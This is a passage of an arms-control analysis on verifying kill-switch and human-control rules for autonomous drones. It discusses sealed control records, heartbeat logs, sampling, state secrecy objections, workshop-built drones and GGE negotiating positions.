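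To detect later changes, inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the software they tested. If investigators recovered a drone with readable memory, they could check whether its software had the same fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the code, which helps with secrecy. This method works badly for weapons whose makers update the software every few weeks, because even harmless updates change the fingerprint. The state would have to register every version, and inspectors would have tested few of them.

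One provision in the GGE's draft touches this problem by asking states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and engages targets. Each state would review its own weapons, so this would not be verification, but it would at least require another review. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the United States said it could not accept the provision, Russia called it redundant, and Brazil called it "absolutely central". Belgium had raised a related worry that the text would have let an employee of the manufacturer authorise changes to a weapon's mission.

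Building the stop function into a separate circuit would make compliance easier to check. A small, fixed device that cuts off the attack whatever the main computer is doing can be the same in every drone of a type, even when the targeting software changes. Inspectors could open a few drones and look for it. A workshop could still remove the device, but that would leave a physical trace, which editing a program may not.

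### Sealed records of human control

In a 2013 working paper for ICRAC, a campaign group of academics, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep evidence that a person had controlled each attack. They did not expect inspectors to prove that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode, since software can add one at any time.

The control station would store what the operator saw, the order to attack and the time, so the evidence would survive when the weapon exploded. It would then seal the record cryptographically so that nobody could alter it later without detection. The state that used the weapon would keep the record. If another state raised a suspicion about a particular attack, inspectors could ask for that record and check that the seal was intact.

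Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme to support a ban on autonomous weapons, so the record has to show that a person approved the target. Under a rule that only requires a kill switch, nobody approves each target, so the record would have to show that a person could have stopped the weapon. To show this, the weapon and the control station could exchange and log a signed signal every second. If the last exchange came 20 seconds before impact and the drone flew at 20 metres a second, nobody could have stopped it over its last 400 metres. Inspectors could compare that distance with what the rule allowed. A drone that flies without any link would generate no such signals, which would show that nobody could have stopped it.

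A sealed record can still be misleading, because the seal proves only that nobody changed it, not that the operator was paying attention. A state could have a soldier approve every target the software suggests without assessing it. The recorded times could be good evidence of this, for example if one person made 40 approvals in a minute.

Sampling would limit the number of disclosures. If a state had sealed records for 10,000 attacks and 1 percent showed a violation, examining 300 chosen at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

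This covers only the attacks that a state records. The obvious way to cheat is to fly some drones without recording them, and investigators would then need outside evidence. Suppose they can identify the owner and serial number of the wreck after one attack in 100. A state that made 300 unrecorded attacks would have a 95 percent chance of leaving at least one identifiable wreck with no matching record. The identifying mark would then help enforce the kill-switch rule. The state could reply that the enemy had captured the drone and launched it, so the wreck would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

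### Secrecy, workshops and armed groups

States object most readily on grounds of secrecy. A sealed record may show how well a sensor works, where a unit was and how it chooses targets. Even the number of records a state seals each day would reveal how many attacks it makes. Türkiye put on record in September that nothing in the final report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. China told the group that legal obligations are "internal affairs" and that there can be no uniform standard for them. When the chair revised the clause on national investigations of incidents, he cut it to what he called the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The group is a long way from accepting foreign inspectors, since it hesitated even over how states should investigate themselves.

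Some of these difficulties can be managed. Inspectors could hold only the seals, in weekly batches, and ask for the full records months later, when the positions in them no longer matter. States also accept intrusive checks when they fear the other side's weapons more than the inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's officers into missile bases during the Cold War, but those inspections covered a few thousand expensive weapons, and the two countries were not at war with each other.

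Compliance is harder to check for cheap drones. Russia and Ukraine each build them by the million. A workshop near the front can bolt a commercial computer to a quadcopter and load software that finds targets, so a unit can design, build and use a weapon within one afternoon. Factory inspections would miss these drones. Inspectors would have to rely on wrecks or sample drones held by combat units, which no army at war is likely to allow. A kill switch requirement would therefore be easiest to verify for large munitions from established arms companies, and hardest for the small drones that armies use in the greatest numbers. An army might still obey the rule for its small drones, because its own officers can inspect workshops that foreigners cannot enter, but compliance would then depend on that army's discipline.

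Armed groups are even harder to hold to such a requirement, because although IHL binds them in an armed conflict, they do not sign arms treaties or admit inspectors. The UN human rights office warned before the review conference that autonomous weapons targeting people could become increasingly accessible to such groups and to criminal organisations, according to A News. Armies that fit kill switches could then face opponents who do not, and might see the extra weight, cost and risk of hacking as a handicap. However, a stop command puts an army at very little disadvantage against a group that cannot jam or forge commands.

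The practical way to influence armed groups is through the states that supply them. Until 3 September the GGE's text included a paragraph instructing states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The chair deleted it, explaining that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it implied a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Germany said for the record that it still considers these issues integral to future negotiations, and India and Armenia wanted the text to address the diversion of weapons to unintended users.

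Restoring the paragraph would give other governments a standard to hold suppliers to, and surviving marks would help show when a supplier had broken it. The standard would do little about a group that buys quadcopters and small computers from ordinary shops, where the seller may not know they will be turned into weapons.
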